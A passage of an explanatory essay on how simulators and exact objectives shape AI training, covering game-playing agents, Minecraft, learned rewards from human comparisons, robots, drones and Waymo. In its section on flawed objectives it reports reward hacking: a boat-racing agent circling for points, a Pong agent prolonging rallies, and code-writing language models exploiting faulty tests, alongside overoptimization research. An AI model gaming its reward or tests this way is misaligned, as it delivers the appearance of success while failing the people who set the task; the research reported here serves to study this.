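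The two-hour limit also understates how much these programs depend on the simulator. It applies to each training run, but the researchers could run the games as often as they liked while designing their methods. Ye and colleagues needed at least 104 training runs just to test their three changes, one for each of four versions in 26 games. A robotics team with only two hours on its robot could not have developed EfficientZero that way. It could still use the finished method, so sample efficiency in games may be useful elsewhere.

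### Learning Atari from recordings

EfficientZero could still try an action and see what happened, but MuZero Unplugged (Schrittwieser et al., 2021) trains only on a fixed set of recordings, using Reanalyse. The objective stays exact because the recordings include the score.

The recordings covered 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each. MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265%, on a scale where 100% is the score of the DQN agent that made the recordings. It equalled or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games. The same network had a median of only 54% when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it only to copy the recorded actions. An exact score therefore let the program improve on its examples.

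The experiment also separated the effect of planning during training from that of planning during play. A network trained on search results reached 203% when it chose actions from its policy alone, and 265% when it also searched during play. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from using the learned model to find better actions for recorded positions.

But DQN
had produced the recordings by practising in a simulator, the emulator, for about 925 hours per game, and its attempts included both successes and mistakes. MuZero Unplugged learned from the results of that practice, though it did none itself. For many real tasks, nobody has a record that covers so many different actions.

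Smaller recordings gave much less reliable results. With 1% of the data, or about nine hours of play, MuZero Unplugged lost by an average of 16 points at Pong, which is played to 21. With 10% it won by about 16. EfficientZero won by 20 points after two hours of live play. However, the two programs differ in more than their data, and MuZero Unplugged did better than EfficientZero in two of the five games that Schrittwieser and colleagues tested at 1%.

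Live play helps because a program that overrates an action will try it, score badly and correct its estimate. A program learning offline may never discover its mistake, because the recordings may not contain that action. Searching further ahead can then make its choices worse, because the search finds the moves that the model overrates.

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced MuZero Unplugged's tree search with a look one step ahead in the learned model. The simpler method scored 43% higher on the Atari recordings and reached the same level of performance in one hour instead of 17.8 hours. Without new play to correct it, a learned model may be accurate enough for a short look ahead but not for a long one.

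### Chess without search

In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that plays strong chess without looking ahead (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search"). They used about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The network learned to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and it plays the move with the highest estimate. Against people on Lichess it earned a rating of 2,895 at blitz, a fast form of chess, and Ruoss and colleagues consider this grandmaster level.

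The human games supplied only the positions, while the estimates came from Stockfish 16, which searched for 50 milliseconds after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* therefore describes the network as imitating Stockfish with this 50-millisecond search limit.

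Stockfish relies heavily on the exact rules of chess. In its 2017 match against AlphaZero, it examined 70 million positions a second on 64 processor threads, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Even at a hundredth of that speed, Stockfish would have examined about 35,000 positions for each label in the training data, or more than 500 trillion in all. AlphaZero's chess training used roughly 1.8 trillion search passes. By this rough estimate, training the network that plays without search took far more simulation than training AlphaZero.

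The labels also contain evaluations of moves the players did not make, which no record of human play could contain. A typical position had about 29 legal moves, and the human had played only one. Stockfish could estimate what was likely to follow from the other 28 because it had the rules.

Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with other programs in a tournament. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, each played with and without search. Without search, they chose the move that led to the position their networks gave the highest value.

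| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

Search raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points, enough for the version with search to take more than 90% of the points in a match against the version without it. A network can learn much of what a search finds, but in chess a search with the exact rules still adds a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues' own network was rated about 400 points below the engine that had labelled its data, and they write that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learns from.

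On Lichess, the network was rated 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes such networks as master level. For comparison, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, although these come from a separate list of computer players.

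The objective was also less exact. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning is a proxy for the result of the game, and Ruoss and colleagues found that a network choosing moves by this estimate didn't always win from winning positions. A checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five both counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the network wasn't trained to prefer the faster one. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To address this, they consulted Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, which meant that their otherwise search-free program relied on a searching one in won positions.

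Later networks that play without search also depend on simulated games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from Chessformer, the strongest of them, which learned from games that a searching program had played against itself. Chessformer's policy imitates the search's choices, and its value predicts the results. The win condition is still exact, but the simulator is used to produce training data instead of during play.

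A stricter test would train a network only on the result of each of the 10 million Lichess games. The objective would be exact, and no program would have searched or practised to produce the data. Ruoss and colleagues did not try this. With three possible results per game, the 10 million results contain at most about 16 million bits of information, whereas Stockfish supplied 15.3 billion estimates. The recorded moves would add information about what people chose to play, but not about what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

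## Minecraft and learned rewards: a simulator without an exact objective

MuZero and its successors kept an exact score while giving up more and more of the simulator. Minecraft allows the opposite test, in which the simulator stays perfect but the exact objective is removed. It is a video game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build in a world of one-metre blocks. Agents practise in the same game they are tested in, so the simulator is perfectly faithful, although it takes more compute to run than chess. Researchers have set some Minecraft tasks with an exact objective and others with only an English description, which allows a nearly controlled comparison between the two.

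### The diamond task: a written objective

Minecraft's diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine one. Making that pickaxe takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A program can easily check whether a player has a diamond, but a player acting at random would almost never find one. The same problem left MuZero with no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

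Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, therefore rewarded the steps along the way, giving DreamerV3 one point for each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with the diamond. They also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and added 0.01 for each heart it regained. Each item earned its point only once per episode, and losing and regaining a heart left the score unchanged, so DreamerV3 could not raise its score by repeating a step. The objective was slightly inexact, since a diamond counted for no more than a stick, but the highest score still required the diamond.

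DreamerV3 gathered experience in the real game and trained its policy on short sequences imagined by its learned model. All ten runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Three other algorithms found none in the same number of steps. DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds without human recordings or a specially designed series of easier tasks. But at the end of training it found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes. It also had simplified controls for breaking blocks and crafting.

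OpenAI's VPT ("Video PreTraining") had already done better with recordings of human play and far more practice. It first learned to imitate human players, then trained by reinforcement learning for about 230,000 hours of play, according to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One version found diamonds in 20% of its attempts.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 without live practice, using 2,541 hours of recorded play and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe. They turned these events into yes-or-no rewards and trained a network to predict them. Dreamer 4 then practised inside its learned model, where both the game and the reward were predictions. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Practice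 in the learned model helped most with the later, harder items. We can't compare the 0.7% directly with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had longer episodes and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Mirror, which Ryu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 when it also learned only from recordings.

### BASALT: the same game without a score

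In the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, entrants submitted programs to do four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house. The house had to match the village's style, and the builder could not harm the village. Recognising a village's style is much harder to program than counting the blocks in a wall. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward. Human judges watched videos of two entries attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system similar to Elo turned these choices into scores.

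*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first winners' methods. The winning team, KAIROS, divided each task into steps by hand and trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and water. It used the network's output to decide when to move to the next step. The runner-up relied on imitating the recordings. All the entries scored about the same on the house task, and even on the cave task the best were far less successful than people.

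The third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried to learn an objective. It had no time to collect human judgements, so it used fixed rules to label pairs of clips, preferring human play to the program's play, the program's play to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The team's reward model, a network that predicts how good behaviour is, learned to pick the preferred clip more than 80% of the time. But training on its scores did not visibly improve the program, and the team left the reward model out of the final entry. The model's accuracy was weak evidence that it had learned the task, because a network can often tell human play from a program's by cues that have nothing to do with how good a waterfall is.

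In 2022 the organisers gave every team VPT, so entrants began with a program that could already move around the world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores, where higher is better:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert A | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
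| Human expert B | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation program | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won mostly by writing human knowledge into code. It trained networks to spot caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote scripts for much of the rest, including fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied what the player had done. Two teams that had set out to learn a reward, KAIROS and KABasalt, finished slightly below the organisers' imitation program. KAIROS this time combined imitation with a reward learned from human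 preferences.

The judges also answered more specific questions about each video. In *BEDD* (2023), Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues report that GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the human experts, but did worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A yes-or-no check for a waterfall would have missed most of the difference between GoUp and the experts. Milani and colleagues also suggest simple measures of progress, such as counting right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks a program has placed, but warn against training on them because a program could easily exploit them.

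BASALT's tasks are much shorter than the diamond task. In the recordings, people took an average of one minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house. If the time a person needs is a rough guide to difficulty, these tasks should have been easier for programs than a 20-minute search for a diamond. Yet VPT found diamonds in a fifth of its attempts, while no entrant came close to the human experts at finding a cave. This suggests that the missing objective was a serious obstacle.

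The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the entrants also had far less computing power than VPT. The organisers retrained the finalists' programs for at most four days on one graphics processor, with up to ten hours of human feedback. VPT's reinforcement learning on the diamond task ran on 720 processors for nine days. A better test would give a BASALT program as much practice as VPT had, but people would still have to score it. The judges' 3,049 comparisons in 2022 took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, whereas AlphaZero's code scored about 1,360 chess games a second. When only people can score the results, scoring may take too long for a program to learn from its practice, even if the practice itself takes little compute.

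### BASALT tasks since the competitions

Mirror has since done well on BASALT's cave and waterfall tasks without any reward. One of its networks, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft video and then on BASALT recordings, generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next. Another network predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce that video. Mirror tries these actions and trains the second network on them and their actual results. After five hours of practice, it had the highest success rates on both tasks among the programs Ryu and colleagues compared.

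Mirror takes its goal from recordings of players and uses practice only to learn how to do what the videos show. It therefore doesn't have to score its attempts, but it has no obvious way to become better than those players. Ryu and colleagues measured success by fixed criteria instead of asking people to judge, so their results don't show whether Mirror has closed the gap in the qualities that judges cared about, such as a waterfall's beauty.

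Another approach is to choose building tasks that a program can check. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 723 construction instructions for language models in Minecraft, each with an automatic test of the result. The tests give the builder a clear objective, but only for instructions precise enough to test.

### Self-play with only a ranking of outcomes

An objective doesn't have to start as numbers. AlphaZero's scoring gives a quick win the same value as a slow one, so programs trained this way occasionally fail to win from a winning position, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network did. The obvious remedy is a bonus for winning quickly, but the designers then have to choose its size.

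*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) avoids this choice by requiring only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Its version of AlphaZero rewards a player with the fraction of recent games whose outcomes were worse than its own. If a win in 11 moves beats 80% of recent results and a win in 15 moves beats 60%, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. As the program improves, quick wins become common and their reward falls, so the program has to keep improving to get the same reward.

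These changing rewards would make a fixed value prediction go out of date. The network therefore predicts the outcome itself: the chances of a win, loss and draw, and how many moves remain if the player wins or loses. If $F$ converts an outcome into its current reward, a position might have the value

$$0.60\,F(\text{win in 11}) + 0.35\,F(\text{loss in 14}) + 0.05\,F(\text{draw})$$

The program can update $F$ after every batch of games without retraining the network from scratch.

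Schmidt and colleagues tested this on a small game in which each side has only a king and tries to capture the other king or reach the far side of the board. Their program learned to play perfectly, winning as fast as possible and delaying losses, in about the time ordinary AlphaZero takes to learn the game. Programs trained only on wins, draws and losses never quite learned to hold out as long as possible in lost positions. A hand-written bonus for speed also worked, and did so sooner, because the ranking method had to collect some outcomes before it could compare them.

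So designers who can rank every outcome don't need to say how much better one is than another. But ranking alone doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking. Here that depended on the mix of recent games, and Schmidt and colleagues offered an optional bonus for cases where the mix leads to bad choices. The ranking was still exact, and a program could apply it to every game, whereas the ranking for a backflip or a village house exists only in people's judgement.

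### Learning a reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train a reward model. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The program acts in the simulator, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
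2. A person watches pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. The person can also call them equal or skip the pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to agree with the person's choices so far.

The reward model gives a score to each moment, and the total over a clip determines how likely a person should be to prefer it. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the total for clip $\sigma$, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

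$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

For totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. The loss is $-\log \hat P$ for the clip that the person chose, so it is 0.31 if they chose the clip with the higher total and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training the reward model minimizes the sum of this loss over all the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes get even obvious choices wrong. They trained several reward models, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

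In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. A person made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the reward model used them to score everything the robot did during training. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the programs' behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the role of the objective more directly than Minecraft does. They took tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the program, and compared learning from human judgements with learning from the score in the same simulator. On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as learning from the true score. With 1,400 comparisons made automatically from the true score, the learned reward worked slightly better than the score itself, perhaps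 because it also rewarded behaviour that usually led to points later.

The results were less even in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program did better than one trained on the game's score with a similar algorithm. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

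An exact objective therefore isn't necessary for learning simple physical skills when simulated practice is plentiful. But these cases were favourable because the robots' true scores were simple formulas involving distance, position and speed, and a judge could usually recognise good behaviour from one or two seconds of it. A judge could tell much less from two seconds of house-building.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true objective. In Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips had come from a poor player, so the comparisons included no such rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct the reward when the program finds a new way to exploit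 it.

### More practice on a flawed objective

The standard example of a program exploiting its score comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which described a program playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but its score came from hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished. DeepMind (2020) classes this as a case where rewarding intermediate steps changed which behaviour was best.

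DreamerV3's points for logs and pickaxes also rewarded intermediate steps, but each item earned points only once. In CoastRunners, the program could keep earning points from the same targets. Suppose a full race earned 1,000 points from targets and a ten-second circle earned 100. The circling boat would catch up after 100 seconds and could then extend its lead until the game ended. A clumsy driver might fail to keep circling, so a program with less practice could have come closer to racing properly. The simulator reproduced the game perfectly, so the program could keep practising the wrong behaviour and get better at it. Language models that learn to write code can exploit faulty tests in a similar way.

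Learned rewards have the same weakness, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how it grows. In its experiments, a proxy reward model supplied the training objective, and a "gold" reward model, standing in for what people really want, scored the results. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell even though the proxy score kept improving, an effect called overoptimization.

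The experiments measured optimization by how far the trained policy had moved from the original one, using a quantity called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as they come apart. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model's size and how much data it was trained on. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when $d=2.7$. It falls back to zero, its value before training, at $d=7.4$, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. For any positive values of the constants, the gold score returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

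A simpler way to use a reward model is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method produced a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores, so the problem wasn't limited to reinforcement learning. Larger policies performed better overall but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing movement away from the original policy did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it.

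Later work also found overoptimization in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Length was one easily exploited feature. Correcting for it changed the balance between performance and distance but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

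The most recent of these studies, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), measured the number of comparisons and the amount of optimization together. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ is the larger term, optimizing harder brings no further benefit unless people also supply more comparisons. The logarithm makes this expensive. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit on performance by only about 41%.

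Under this rule only the smaller term matters, whereas under the product $S=o\times m$, improving either the objective or the practice always helps as long as the other is above zero. The experiments used language models and an artificial judge, so the exact rule may not carry over to robots or Minecraft. If something like it does, a program with a learned objective and a simulator that takes little compute will soon need better judgements more than it needs practice. AlphaZero never reached that point, because its win condition could correctly score every game it played.

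## Physical robots and cars: a clear goal with an imperfect simulator

Many physical tasks have a clear goal but no perfect simulator, the reverse of the situation in Minecraft. Anyone can check whether a Rubik's Cube is solved or which drone finished first, but no program can compute exactly how a plastic cube will slip between a robot's fingers. To give a robot anything like AlphaZero's amount of practice, its designers have to use a simulator that is wrong in places.

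### Is physics a rulebook?

Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, thought this difference from board games was only a matter of scale. King wrote that the real world, like chess, "follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'". In King's view, real problems just have many more possible moves, and researchers could simulate the physical world and train a neural network on the results.

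The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He agreed with King about simple mechanical tasks but doubted that practice in simulation could take AI far beyond human ability at most other tasks. One of his examples is a program that designs rockets by launching them in simulation. No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmers have to decide what to leave out. To decide well, they need to know how rockets fail, for example when fuel sloshes around in a tank and pushes the rocket off course. But they can already design the rocket to avoid the failures they know about, and they will probably leave the ones they don't know about out of the simulator.

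Lee also pointed out that a simulator needs a starting position as well as rules. A chess program has the position of every piece, but a program planning an invasion of Taiwan would need data on troop positions, secret weapons and morale, none of which follow from the laws of physics. Other people's behaviour is even harder to simulate, since an accurate simulation of a police officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain. Lee concluded that building an accurate simulator first requires real-world data, which an AI would have to collect as slowly as people do.

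### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI set out in May 2017 to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the program could do this in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the real hand could only turn a block. The real hand first solved the cube in 2019. The goal was the same throughout, so the two-year delay roughly measures how much the imperfect simulator mattered.

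An ordinary program worked out the steps for solving the puzzle, and the neural network learned to carry them out with the robot's fingers. In training, the network received 5 points for each completed step and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for getting closer to the next step.

Friction and elasticity are very hard to measure in a robot hand or a cube, and OpenAI matched its simulated cube to a real one only roughly. It relied instead on domain randomization, training the network in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. A network that works in all of them is more likely to work in reality.

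The project's paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), describes how OpenAI automated this. Each property, such as the cube's size, has a range of values. At first the two ends of each range are equal, so there is only one version of the simulator. The training program then repeatedly sets one property to an end of its range and tests the network. It moves that end outwards if the network does well enough and back inwards if the network does badly. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

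No fixed way of moving the fingers suits all these conditions, so OpenAI gave the network a memory that let it adapt during an attempt. In simulated tests, the first flip of the cube took longest, and later ones were about 1.6 seconds faster. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the network slowed down and then recovered.

Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers then gave the real hand ten attempts with a cube containing sensors that measured the angles of its faces. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo and 20% of the time on the hardest, which take 26. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and 0%.

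The hardest scramble takes 43 steps, counting flips of the whole cube. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate would mean that each step had about a 96% chance of success. A small difference between simulation and reality can therefore ruin a long task, even if the robot does each step fairly reliably.

OpenAI measured the difference more directly on the easier task of turning a block, where a perfect score was 50 successes in a row:

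| Training method | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two networks trained for 14 days differed only in their simulated training conditions. The one that scored slightly higher in simulation did much worse on the real hand. The simulated test favoured it because the test drew its conditions from the same manually chosen ranges as that network's training, so a team without a robot to test on would have picked the wrong network.

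The breadth of the randomization can be measured by its entropy, which for $d$ properties is

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L)$$

Doubling every range adds about 0.69 to the entropy. The two networks with automatic ranges had entropies of 0.126 and 0.393, so the longest run's ranges were typically about 30% wider. That run also had far more training, so the wider ranges may not account for all of its improvement.

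Randomization mattered even more for vision. A network trained on unvaried computer-generated images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. When the training images varied in lighting, colours and camera angles, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### Correcting the simulator for a racing drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, made their simulator more accurate, whereas OpenAI had made its network tolerate an inaccurate one. Their drone, Swift, raced human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. It first trained in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation and equals about 12 days of flying at 100 commands a second.

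The researchers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and found two sorts of error. The drone's estimates of its own position drifted partly at random, so they added similar random drift to the simulator. Errors in the simulated motion were mostly repeatable, and the simulator could correct them by looking up similar moments in the recordings:

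$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{simulated}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i^{\text{error}}$$

Here $a$ is the drone's acceleration, and the sum covers the five recorded moments at which its motion and thrust were most similar. Swift trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. This was about 56 hours of simulated flight, or roughly 4,000 seconds for every second of recorded flight. A second round of corrections changed its lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

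Swift needed more real data than those 50 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues had already used flights on the same track to model the air's effect on the drone, and flight logs to model its battery and motors.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It beat Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, in 5 of 9 races, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9. Its best time was 17.5 seconds, half a second faster than the best human time. The pilots had a week to practise on the track.

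Swift's training objective differed slightly from winning. It rewarded progress towards the next gate, smooth flying and keeping the gate in view, and it penalised crashes, but it didn't account for the opponent. Human pilots can slow down when they have a clear lead, whereas Swift always flew to minimise its expected time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Training it to win against simulated opponents might have prevented some of the crashes.

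Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three rival methods in simulators of different accuracy. With simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all three completed the track, and the fastest was the one that calculated the quickest path in advance. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensors, none of them finished a single lap. One had been trained with domain randomization, so randomization doesn't always make up for a lack of real data.

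Swift could still fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the drone researcher Guido de Croon also listed wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones as difficulties. In April 2025 a drone from de Croon's university, Delft University of Technology, beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers, not the researchers, controlled the track and the hardware.

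### Waymo: 1,000 simulated miles for every real one

The goal of driving is harder to state than the goal of a race. For example, a car should stop at a red light unless a police officer waves it through. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee noted that the simulated distance was about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. The cars still had trouble following directions from police officers, and Waymo did not yet offer driverless freeway rides.

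In February 2026, Waymo announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo said the model could simulate events that its cars had never recorded, such as a tornado. This weakens Lee's argument a little, because the data behind a simulator need not come from the task itself, although it still has to come from the real world.

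UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* also reports that the service grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that it operates in 15 markets. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Using crash reports that the law requires, Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, and Waymo's figure for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95% fewer. The human figures exclude freeways. Lee had written that Waymo's software did not seem to have achieved superhuman driving, but by this measure it now has on city streets.

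But Lee's example of the police officer held up well. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three others had driven into a construction zone the day before. California banned the cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It also issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, about officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

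We can't tell from these failures whether the simulator or the objective was the bigger cause. Police officers are hard to simulate, but their instructions also override the ordinary rules, which makes the objective harder to write. Waymo's trouble with school buses fits neither explanation well. The rule to stop when a bus flashes its red lights is clear, and a stopped bus should be fairly easy to simulate. Yet Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing such buses, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

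### How accurate must a simulator be?

A simple bound makes the question more precise. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be how well a policy $\pi$ does at the real task and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ how well it does in simulation. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in simulation and $\pi^*$ the best in reality, then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

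If a simulator's estimate of any policy's success rate is off by at most 5 percentage points, the policy that does best in the simulator will have a real success rate at most 10 points below that of the best policy.

The simulator has to be this accurate for every policy that training might produce, including strange ones that no person would try. Training favours whatever scores well, so it tends to find behaviour that scores better in the simulator than it would in reality. The method that calculated the quickest path for a drone performed best in the simplified simulator but could not finish a lap in a realistic one. An inexact simulator can therefore turn an exact objective into a proxy, and more practice can then make real performance worse, as it did with learned rewards.

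The amount of simulator error a task can tolerate depends partly on whether the robot can recover from mistakes. OpenAI's hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube, but it could usually turn it back. A drone that clips a gate at racing speed may be unable to recover, so Swift needed a simulator that matched reality more closely. A little data was enough to achieve that match because Swift flew one type of drone on one track. Waymo's cars meet far more varied situations, and hundreds of millions of miles of real driving have not covered them all.

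A simulator can also leave out whatever doesn't affect the decision. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, describes a simulated robot that has to reach a distant point in an unfamiliar building. The robot treats each unexplored opening as a possible move that either leads to the goal or forces it to try another opening. A network estimates the probability of each outcome, and the robot searches through sequences of these moves much as AlphaZero searches through a game. It doesn't have to predict the colour of the floor tiles, just as MuZero's learned model doesn't have to reproduce the board. But Stein notes that this model would be useless for washing dishes, so each new task needs its own decision about what to leave out.

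Lee is therefore right that a useful simulator needs real-world data, but the amount ranges from rough measurements of a cube to millions of miles of driving. The hand also shows that an inaccurate simulator can be useful if its designers know roughly what it gets wrong. OpenAI varied friction and mass because it knew they mattered, and added random disturbances to stand in for effects it had not modelled. Such disturbances might prepare a rocket for a gust of wind, but they would not reveal that someone had ordered a part that can't withstand the heat.

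## Go and Diplomacy: both conditions hold and self-play still falls short

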